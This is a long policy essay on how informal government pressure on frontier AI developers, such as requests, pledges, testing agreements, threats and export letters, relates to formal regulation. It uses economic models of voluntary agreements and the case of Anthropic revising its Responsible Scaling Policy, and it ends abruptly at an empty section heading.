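# When Informal Government Influence over AI Developers Gives Way to Formal Regulation

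## What counts as informal influence, and what counts as regulation?

A government uses informal influence when it asks, persuades or threatens the companies that build advanced AI, negotiates promises with them, or attaches terms to a purchase, all without a binding general rule. Formal regulation is a published, binding rule for a class of companies, with penalties for breach and a route to the courts. Direct intervention is a third category, in which a government orders a single company to act or takes control of its operations or assets. People often call this regulation because it has the force of law, although it doesn't require a general rule.

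The distinction between informal influence and regulation matters most when a company wants to refuse. A developer can look up the fine for breaking a statute, but it may never learn the consequences of declining an informal request.

### The companies and the agencies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The category has no fixed boundary. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the promises seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A definition that loose can work for a voluntary pledge, but a binding rule usually needs a numerical threshold.

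In the United States, AI developers' main government contact is a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was renamed in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported, so nobody's duties changed. CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses both abbreviations.

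The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. None of these tasks would let the center stop a release. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the Spanish text of a November 2026 Associated Press story. The White House's control over the center is also partly informal, since the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the English version, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

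The Commerce Department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Export Administration Regulations and, unlike CAISI, can forbid exports. Some of its controls apply to listed products. Others, called "catch-all" controls, depend on what an exporter knows about the end use. In guidance on chips for training AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) warned that an exporter may need a licence if it knows that the resulting model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The US Defense Department has a different kind of power because, as a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts.

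Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models by agreement with the companies. Rishi Sunak's government obtained pre-release access for it to the most advanced models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development*, part of a taxonomy of government interventions in AI. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, can back its requests with a statute about AI models, because it supervises the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models.

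### A scale of force

Four questions place any government measure on a scale:

- Is there a published rule?
- Does it bind a class of companies or only one?
- What follows a refusal?
- Can a court review it?

The table applies them to eight forms of pressure, ordered from least to most legal force. The answers are typical, and particular cases will differ.

| Form | Published rule? | Whom it binds | What follows a refusal | Court review |
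|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | Nobody | Nothing stated | Very little to review |
| Voluntary commitment | A published promise | Nobody in law | Embarrassment, perhaps a push for legislation | None on the promise itself |
| Testing agreement | Often only an announcement | At most the company that signs | Lost goodwill and lost government feedback | Unlikely |
| Contract condition | No, only the contract | The supplier | A lost sale | Yes, on the contract |
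| Threat | No | Nobody in law | Whatever the official can carry out | Hard without proof of coercion |
| Order to one company under an existing law | Only the older law behind it | One company | Legal penalties | Yes |
| General statute | Yes | A class of companies | Penalties set in the text | Yes |
| Government control | Only the law that permits it | One company, as a rule | The state acts anyway | Yes, often after the event |

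Informal influence includes everything from requests to threats. Formal regulation includes general statutes and the binding rules that agencies issue under them. Orders to one company and government control are direct intervention.

Testing agreements rank above pledges because the company gives the government access to its models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two in the United States, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Under these agreements, government evaluators test models before public release, and developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In August 2026 the White House added a framework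 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

Threats are harder to place on the scale because they usually accompany other measures. The Global Network Initiative page uses the verb "jawbone" for officials who use the prospect of regulatory action, or of withheld benefits, to push companies into changing their models. An official can do this while asking politely. The broader term, regulatory threat, refers to the expectation that refusal will lead to a law, an order or the loss of government business. Where that expectation is strong, a pledge or a testing agreement is voluntary mainly on paper, and outsiders can't tell this from the text. The scale therefore ranks measures by their legal form, which is a rough guide to their effect. A request from an official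 who could issue a binding order the next week may well move a company faster than a statute with a small fine.

### A pledge, a phone call and a statute

Take the public pledge first. In September 2026 the heads of several technology companies, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms are public. Signatories are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). So there is a published text, but it covers only those who signed, and a competitor who stayed away owes nothing. The accord is "morally binding", which is a way of admitting that no legal penalty follows a breach. No court can enforce it as it stands.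 (A consumer-protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deception, but the penalty would then come from a different law.)

Pledges are also often worded too loosely for anyone to establish a breach, a weakness that the four questions only partly cover. In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to release model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, "only when intended". Ee and O'Brien observed that the text did not explain how a company should decide this, or how safety test results should affect a decision to release. They also questioned how forceful such promises could be without legislation.

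Suppose an official telephones a developer and asks it to hold back a new model for a month. The request is unpublished and concerns one company, whose competitors may not hear of it. The official need not mention any consequence of refusal, and much of the call's force comes from leaving the company to guess. A court would have almost nothing to examine, because there is no document or formal decision and the company itself moved the release date. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when a developer previewed new models to the US government and, at the government's request, launched them first to a "small group of trusted partners". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model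 releases". If that process came to mean that every developer waited for approval before launching, though no law required it, the result would be de facto licensing.

A statute requiring incident reports is clearly regulation, and California passed one for frontier developers in 2025, SB 53. The legislature publishes the text, and the duty applies to every company that meets the definition, including those that would never have signed a pledge. The text sets the penalty, so a company can work out in advance what it would owe for not reporting. It can challenge a fine or the statute itself in court. These features don't guarantee good reports, and a developer under a narrow reporting law could easily disclose less than one that cooperates voluntarily with CAISI.

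### Two tools that bind one company

American officials who want to do more than make requests, but have no AI statute to rely on, can use older laws. Two of these come up repeatedly in disputes with AI developers.

The Defense Production Act was passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), it lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work for national defence, and to obtain information from businesses. The act also provides for voluntary agreements with industry, according to ASPR's government overview, *The Defense Production Act*, so a single statute supports both compulsion and voluntary cooperation.

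To use the contract power, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Computing capacity might pass that test. A trained model fits less easily, because a developer can sell access to the army and to everyone else at once. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the stopgap funding bill that runs to December 11, 2026 includes another extension, according to a trade association's summary, ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

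An "is informed" letter from the export-control bureau tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and can cover items that were previously uncontrolled, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported. The bureau can send a letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach, for example, the military-intelligence services of China or Russia. Whether this power covers AI models is in dispute. Mayer Brown called its use against Anthropic in June 2026 novel, and one of Anthropic's customers has asked a court to strike the order down.

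### Codification, an order, and control

Informal influence can give way to something firmer in three different ways. Pre-release testing illustrates the differences. Suppose the main developers already let CAISI test their models by agreement.

Codification would turn that practice into a legal duty, with a statute requiring every developer above some threshold to submit its models. Competitors would face the same requirement, and the companies would still decide what to build and, within the rule, when to sell it. The duty would last until the legislature repealed it.

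An order to one company might bar it from offering a single model abroad without a licence. The company's rivals could keep selling, and the official who signed the order could relax or withdraw it the following week. The order's terms need not resemble any earlier voluntary practice.

Under government control, the state would have taken over the company's operations or assets, so officials would decide what it trains and who gets to use its models. The government would then handle testing internally.

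If we count all of these as "regulation", we will find that voluntary arrangements nearly always end in regulation, but we will learn little about what causes a legislature to act. One can still lead to another. According to Export Compliance Daily, the export-control bureau sent "is informed" letters to chip companies in 2022 before issuing its general rule on chip exports to China on October 7 that year. Mayer Brown suggested a similar path for AI models, in which the bureau would publish the technical thresholds that concern it so that all developers could see them.

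Formal requirements can also give way to informal influence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act's authority to collect information to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order within a week of returning to office in January 2025, and the testing institute continued to work through voluntary agreements with developers.

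A rule can also lose its force without being repealed. On January 13, 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published an export rule that required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the requirement as worldwide. The rule covered a whole class of companies and carried penalties. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing it, as Mayer Brown notes. After that, a developer that ignored the rule risked about as much as one that broke a pledge, except that a later administration could resume enforcement if the rule was still in place. Seventeen months after the rule appeared, the Commerce Department sought to control who could use an American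 model by writing to one company.

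## Why do governments start with requests, and why do companies agree?

An official can ask a company to change course with just a phone call, long before anyone could write a rule. An American agency that wants a general rule usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend the result in court, and a statute needs majorities in both houses of Congress. In *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2001) studied deals in which companies promise to pollute less while a regulator encourages or supervises them. They wrote that such deals let the regulator protect the environment with less cost and less confrontation than traditional rules.

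Most research on voluntary agreements between governments and companies concerns pollution, because they have signed hundreds of environmental agreements since the early 1990s. AI developers face similar incentives, although a developer can abandon a promise about testing more easily than a factory can remove a pollution filter.

### What officials gain by asking first

Officials often don't know enough to write a good rule. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of industry self-regulation in European environmental policy, notes that politicians increasingly rely on private actors in technically complex areas because those actors know more. The knowledge gap is wide in AI, where the developer holds the model and most of the test results. Testing agreements like CAISI's narrow it.

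Voluntary practice can also serve as a trial run for a law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that lawmakers need evidence that a practice works before making it compulsory. He points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations and federal regulators later built formal rules on them. He also warns against writing rules too soon, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires environmental reviews. The act has stalled clean-energy projects for years, and a full review sometimes takes more than four or five years.

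Sometimes a government asks because it doesn't have the votes. Guy Halfteck examined ten cases of a harsher version of this in a 2006 draft article, *Legislative Threats*. A legislator tells a company, a profession or a university to change its conduct or face a hostile law, and implicitly promises to drop the law if the target complies. One lawmaker can change policy this way without persuading a majority. The president has nothing to veto and the courts have no statute to review. (The trick works only if the target is unsure of the vote count, since a company that knew the bill would fail could ignore it.)

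Halfteck concedes that threats can control behaviour better than statutes where conditions change quickly, because companies know their own business and the state spends less on enforcement. He still concludes that the long-run damage to constitutional government outweighs these gains in every case. He prefers laws that target outcomes or risks, take effect after a delay, and expire when conditions set in advance are met. Companies would know the duty was coming and have time to act, so such a law would keep some of a threat's influence while also requiring a legislative majority.

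The best-known defence of government threats, Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011), argues that threats from agencies suit rapidly changing industries and are much harder to justify in settled ones. An agency facing a new technology can make a rule, but it would be writing a guess based on poor information into law and inviting years of litigation. It can leave the industry alone, but then companies set their norms and business models with no public say. Or it can use a warning letter, a speech or a private meeting to state the conduct it wants and hint at action, and it can usually withdraw the threat if it turns out to be wrong. AI in 2023 closely fitted Wu's description of a rapidly changing industry.

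One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications they chose. The commission soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The commission did not adopt similar formal rules until 2010.

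Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, treats the same story as a warning, since courts later found that the commission had no statutory power to regulate the internet in this way. He thinks Wu is wrong to limit the choice to a rule or inaction, because an agency can also open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and then stop it. He adds that an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. If companies obey the threat, the official's mistake harms them, and if they can safely ignore it, the agency gains nothing.

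Wu's best argument for starting with informal threats is that an agency can undo a mistaken threat faster than a mistaken rule. Brito replies that Wu gives no evidence that agencies withdraw threats, and that officials have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason not to. The next administration stopped enforcing the Biden administration's export rule on closed model weights, which also suggests that Wu overrates the difference in speed. Speed can also be a reason not to start informally. Wildeford worries that AI may advance too fast for voluntary practices to become law in time, and that there might be no second attempt after a catastrophe.

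### Why a company says yes

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary measures to prevent or soften a law, which is called forestalling. This can benefit a company even if the measures achieve as much as the law would have. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, explain that by acting voluntarily, a company threatened with a rigid rule gains the freedom to choose its own methods, and a company threatened with a tax avoids paying it. German energy companies made their promises under threat of a carbon tax, and the threat of a tax on packaging materials led to similar agreements in Norway.

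There is experimental evidence that companies can forestall regulation by reducing demand for it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials who learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Experiments can't reproduce the politics of a real bill, but these suggest that a modest promise from all the major companies may delay regulation more than a demanding one from a single company.

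Companies have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on a threat. Some governments offer benefits in return. Innes and Sam (2008) describe an American environmental programme, Performance Track, whose members had to report less often and received more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. A frontier developer may hope for government contracts, access to officials, and test results on hacking or weapons that it would struggle to produce alone. Delmas and Terlaak also list the chance to build skills before competitors do and to show customers that the company behaves responsibly.

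Competition also gives companies a reason to agree. A developer that pays for long safety tests can fall behind one that skips them, so it has reason to want its rivals to run them too. A public pledge signed by the whole industry is one way to achieve this. Lawsuits may be another, because, as Wildeford explains, courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A practice that begins as a promise can thus become the standard by which a court judges a company that never made the promise. A company that has already paid for most of what a proposed law requires may also come to support the law, since the new costs would fall mainly on others.

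### The price of refusing

Economists treat forestalling as a comparison of two costs. Let V be the cost to a company of a voluntary burden, R the cost to it of a law, and p the chance that the law will pass if the company refuses. A company that cares only about expected cost accepts when

V ≤ p × R

Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer sees a 40 percent chance of that law if it refuses a request. Refusing has an expected cost of $40 million, so the developer will accept any voluntary burden up to that amount, such as a promise that costs $25 million. That promise is worth making only while the chance of the law is above 25 percent. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the developer has a financial reason to refuse, even if the technology is just as dangerous as before.

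The other motives reduce V. If cooperation brings the same developer $20 million in contracts and goodwill, the promise has a net cost of $5 million and still pays when the chance of a law is 10 percent. Outsiders who see a company keep its word therefore can't tell whether it fears a law or hopes for government business. A change in Congress can end cooperation driven by the threat of a law, but cooperation driven by contracts may continue after that threat is gone.

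A company can also spend money to lower p, the chance of a law. Cutting it from 40 to 10 percent saves the developer $30 million in expected cost, so the developer would pay up to that much for lobbying that achieved the cut. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a law depends on a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In that model, an agreement that improves on the status quo always emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota that the legislature would otherwise impose. In Glachant's (2004) model, which accounts for such agreements generally not being legally binding, a voluntary agreement never reaches the best outcome for society, though it sometimes does better than the law that a lobbied legislature would pass.

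### When the government stops asking

A government legislates when it expects the public benefit of a law, beyond what voluntary measures already deliver, to outweigh the political and administrative burden of passing and running it. That burden includes the votes a leader has to trade, the other bills that are delayed, and the staff needed to write and defend the rules.

Companies' promises can prevent a law by reducing how much it would add. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth $150 million, the companies' promises already bring $90 million, and legislating would cost the equivalent of $80 million. The law would add $60 million, less than it costs, so the government leaves the promises in place. If the companies had refused, the law would have added the full $150 million and the government would have passed it. Companies rarely know the political cost of legislating in advance,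 because it depends on votes that nobody has counted, so their p is a guess at how likely it is that the cost is low enough for a law to follow a refusal.

If officials conclude after a serious failure that the danger is twice what they thought, the law is worth $300 million and the promises $180 million. The gain from legislating rises to $120 million, and the government legislates even though every company has kept its word. A company that expects this may offer much more to reduce that gain again.

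An election changes the political cost of passing a law. A friendlier majority might lower it from $80 million to $50 million, so a gain of $60 million would be enough even without an accident. A hostile majority might raise it to $200 million. Then even a flat refusal would not bring a law, so companies would put p near zero and keep the $25 million promise only if it paid for itself in other ways. An accident can also lower the political cost, since legislators who opposed a bill may find it harder to vote against it in the following weeks.

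The company's half of this model follows Segerson and Miceli (1998), *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, the standard reference in this field. The related *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who can reach an agreement under the threat of a law. With a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The agreed amount of clean-up generally rises with the chance of a law and can reach the best level for society if that chance is high enough, though this is not guaranteed. The inequality above keeps the core of that result but leaves out the bargaining over how much to clean up. The government's half is a looser simplification with no single source. It most resembles a model in which the cost of politics falls on the public. The dollar figures are invented.

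### Keeping the public out of politics

That model comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. Companies move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to make the effort to organise, which includes learning about the issue and agreeing on a lobbying strategy. If they organise, they and the companies compete to influence the rule the government sets. Finally, the companies produce and sell.

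In this game, companies cut pollution to keep consumers out of politics. Each voluntary cut benefits consumers whether or not they push for a stricter rule, but it benefits them more if they don't, so after enough cuts, pushing isn't worth the cost. This works only when the cost of organising is in a middle range. If organising is very expensive, consumers never enter politics and companies have no reason to act. If it is very cheap, companies may find it too expensive to keep consumers out and give up. Companies that coordinate can prevent consumers from organising over a wider range of these costs than companies acting alone.

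Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of seventeen toxic chemicals that no rule then limited. Total releases in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the regulatory threat. After they allowed for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join, releases were lower in states where more people belonged. Membership is an imperfect measure, since these states may differ in other ways that affect pollution. The voluntary cuts also followed a binding duty to report, which matters for AI. In 1987 the federal government had begun to require public disclosure of toxic releases, and Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that disclosure strengthened the threat in most states.

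They also found that, under certain conditions, consumers are better off with voluntary measures than if they had fought for a rule, once lobbying costs are counted. This result assumes that a voluntary measure is binding once a company adopts it, as when a factory builds cleaner equipment into its production line. The assumption fits AI badly because AI developers mostly make promises, which they can withdraw. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in early 2025.

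### What stands behind the request

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for self-regulation that works because the state could legislate instead. Héritier and Eckert studied industries in Europe and found that the threat of legislation does prompt companies to regulate themselves. Segerson's (2018) review of research on regulatory threats cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work alongside a strong threat.

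The threat of legislation doesn't always lead companies to regulate themselves. Meyer examined intermodal transport, the movement of freight by a combination of road, rail and sea, where the European Commission threatened to legislate unless the industry regulated itself. The industry found the threat very credible, and European institutions had an unusual degree of control over the private process, but the expected self-regulation did not appear. A credible threat gives companies a reason to act, but an industry may not be able to agree on what to do.

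Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a pyramid of options an agency might use. Persuasion is at the base because the agency uses it most. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The agency starts with persuasion, escalates only when a company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Companies respond to persuasion because they know they could eventually lose their licence. A second pyramid ranks whole styles of regulation in the same way, from self-regulation at the base to commands with automatic punishment at the top.

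U.S. federal officials can make requests of AI developers, and they can use strong measures such as an "is informed" letter or the Defense Production Act, but Congress has given them few moderate penalties aimed at AI models. California's statute provides for fines, but the state government controls those. Federal threats over small lapses are therefore hard to believe. A developer that hands over a test report two weeks late knows that nobody will invoke the Defense Production Act over it. An official who does want to escalate may have to go straight to a measure that shuts a product out of foreign markets.

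### Where the sums break down

The simple model treats R as a known number, but a developer deciding whether to refuse a request in 2026 doesn't know what a future federal statute would contain, which models it would cover, or how large the fines would be. This uncertainty matters little if the company cares only about averages, since a law that is equally likely to cost $20 million or $180 million still costs $100 million on average. A company that fears the worse outcome will accept a promise costing more than $40 million to avoid that risk. Disagreement between the two sides is a bigger problem. An official who thinks refusal would cost a developer $40 million may demand a promise costing $30 million from a company that puts the cost of refusal at $10 million, and the talks fail. Segerson and Miceli's finding that a deal always exists depends on both sides seeing the same odds.

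The model also assumes that the state can carry out its threat and keep its side of the bargain. A White House that accepts a pledge can't stop Congress or California from legislating anyway. If signing lowers the chance of a law from 40 percent to 25 percent instead of to zero, the pledge is worth only 15 percent of $100 million, or $15 million, and a $25 million promise isn't worth making even though the original threat was strong. Cooperation may also reveal how much a company can bear. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that self-regulation can forestall a law but can also lead regulators to demand more from the companies that volunteered if a law comes anyway.

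Brito describes a small company, Maxfield & Oberton, that sold tiny magnetic balls as a desk toy called Buckyballs. Children had suffered intestinal blockages after swallowing such magnets. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission objected to the age label in 2010, the company removed it, added warnings and worked with the commission on a voluntary recall. Despite this cooperation, Brito says, the commission's threats later drove the company out of business. Brito writes as a critic, and the commission was concerned about injured children. Still, a developer that expects one request to lead to more will value its first concession at less than p times R.

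Finally, the inequality describes one company. Segerson and Wu (2006) note that the regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model negotiates with a single company or a representative of the industry. The White House deals with several competing frontier developers, and each gains if the others' promises are enough to prevent a law.

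## What makes informal influence weaken?

### Free-riding

When several companies face the same threat of a law, each would rather the others made the promises that remove it. Suppose the White House asks each of five developers for the promise that costs $25 million, and a law would still cost each of them $100 million. If all five promise, no law passes. Each refusal adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a law, so if all five refuse, the chance is 40 percent, as in the single-company example.

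A developer that refuses saves $25 million and raises its expected costs by $8 million (8 percent of $100 million), so it comes out $17 million ahead. This is true however many of the others have already refused, so all five refuse. Each then expects to lose $40 million, when it would have paid only $25 million if all five had kept the promise. Each refusal adds $40 million to the five companies' combined expected costs, but the company that refuses bears only a fifth of that.

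The effect of a company's refusal depends on how it changes the threat of regulation. Dawson and Segerson modelled a regulator that sets a pollution target for a whole industry and imposes a tax if the industry misses it. In their two-company example, the companies emit 20 units together and the target is 16. If both take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut all 4 units and earns $84, while the other cuts nothing and earns $100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with $64. So one company makes all the cuts, because $84 is better than $64, and the other free-rides. In the general model, with many companies, a sub-group usually meets the target alone. The agreement survives, but total clean-up costs are higher than under the tax because a few companies do all the cutting.

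That agreement holds because one more exit would certainly bring the tax. The five developers could face a similar threat if the chance of a law were zero as long as three of them kept the promise, but 40 percent if only two did. Each of the three would save $25 million by leaving and lose $40 million, so it would stay. It would also be stable for all five to refuse, since a company that joined alone would pay $25 million without making a law less likely. But governments rarely make threats this exact about AI. Pollution also differs from AI because a factory can cut 4 units to cover for a rival that cuts none, while a developer can't make up for a rival's untested model by testing its own twice.

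The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the classic real case. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier in the decade. The share of the public with an unfavourable view of the industry was rising from 40 to 58 percent. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what a company should set up but let it decide how far to cut pollution. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded itself once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

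*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using federal reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which took part in 1990. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies with higher emissions than predicted joined more often. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership brought no gain. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

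Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over those years, so anyone who looked only at the total might have credited the programme. By 2002 the programme had become stricter, with a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

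### Promises that nobody can check

In the five-company example, a refusal carries an $8 million risk because officials notice it. If a company instead signs the promise and quietly does nothing, and officials have a one-in-four chance of finding out, its risk falls to $2 million. Companies that keep their word also lose, since outsiders can't tell them from the ones that don't. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) criticizes theorists for neglecting the obvious point that someone has to enforce even a voluntary agreement and pay for doing so.

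The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It uses 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the text of the eight commitments, such as whether a company offers bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question, based on evidence the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the initial scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

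The average company scored 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored above that, with OpenAI at 83 percent, Anthropic at 80, Google at 77, Microsoft at 73, and Amazon and Meta at 67 each. The other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Apple, which signed last, in July 2024, scored 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They averaged 34 percent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-made images and sound, means little because many of the companies made no such models and passed automatically.

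A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published proof that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. But the study found that well over a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider relying on their publications could not tell whether 11 of them were protecting their weights as promised. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor this.

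If unverifiable promises do weaken first, we would expect developers to stop keeping the promises that are hard to keep and hard to observe before those that are easy to keep and visible. The scores fit that pattern, but the secrecy that good security requires would produce the same pattern.

### Competitors who keep going

A rival's progress can make a promise more expensive to keep. If holding back a model for safety work costs a developer $25 million, but a competitor launches in the meantime and takes $60 million of its sales, keeping the promise costs $85 million. The developer would break it even if doing so were certain to raise the chance of a law to 40 percent.

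Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest AI case. The policy, which the company published in September 2023, tied safeguards to levels of model capability. If a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would not train or release it. Anthropic had not promised this to a government, but similar frameworks became the core of the safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have adopted such a framework.

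Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the pledge to pause. The main reason the policy gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

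Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons as well. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company also could not achieve the strictest protections, those against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called these protections "currently not possible" and said they would probably need help from national-security agencies.

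Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also committed to publishing safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a risk report every three to six months. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor close to building such a model had shown strong safety measures that Anthropic did not yet match. Anthropic's promise about its own conduct thus came to depend largely on whether its rivals behaved well. The company has kept revising the text, and its changelog lists version 3.4 on July 8, 2026.

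Critics objected more to the broken expectation than to the economics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make one if Anthropic couldn't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He granted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. One reader commented under the post that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment.

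Williams and Freund found the earlier escape clause in a footnote, so Karnofsky is right about the text. But they say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding. They disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance, because a company that must pause at a threshold has a reason to deny reaching it. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will weaken their pledges without adding reports like Anthropic's. They think that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

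Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it reached the levels at which a pause was likely. It says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others go ahead, had not yet arisen. This is discouraging for a government that relies on such promises, whichever side is right about the footnote, because the expectation of competition was enough to make a developer withdraw one.

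### A government that promises not to regulate

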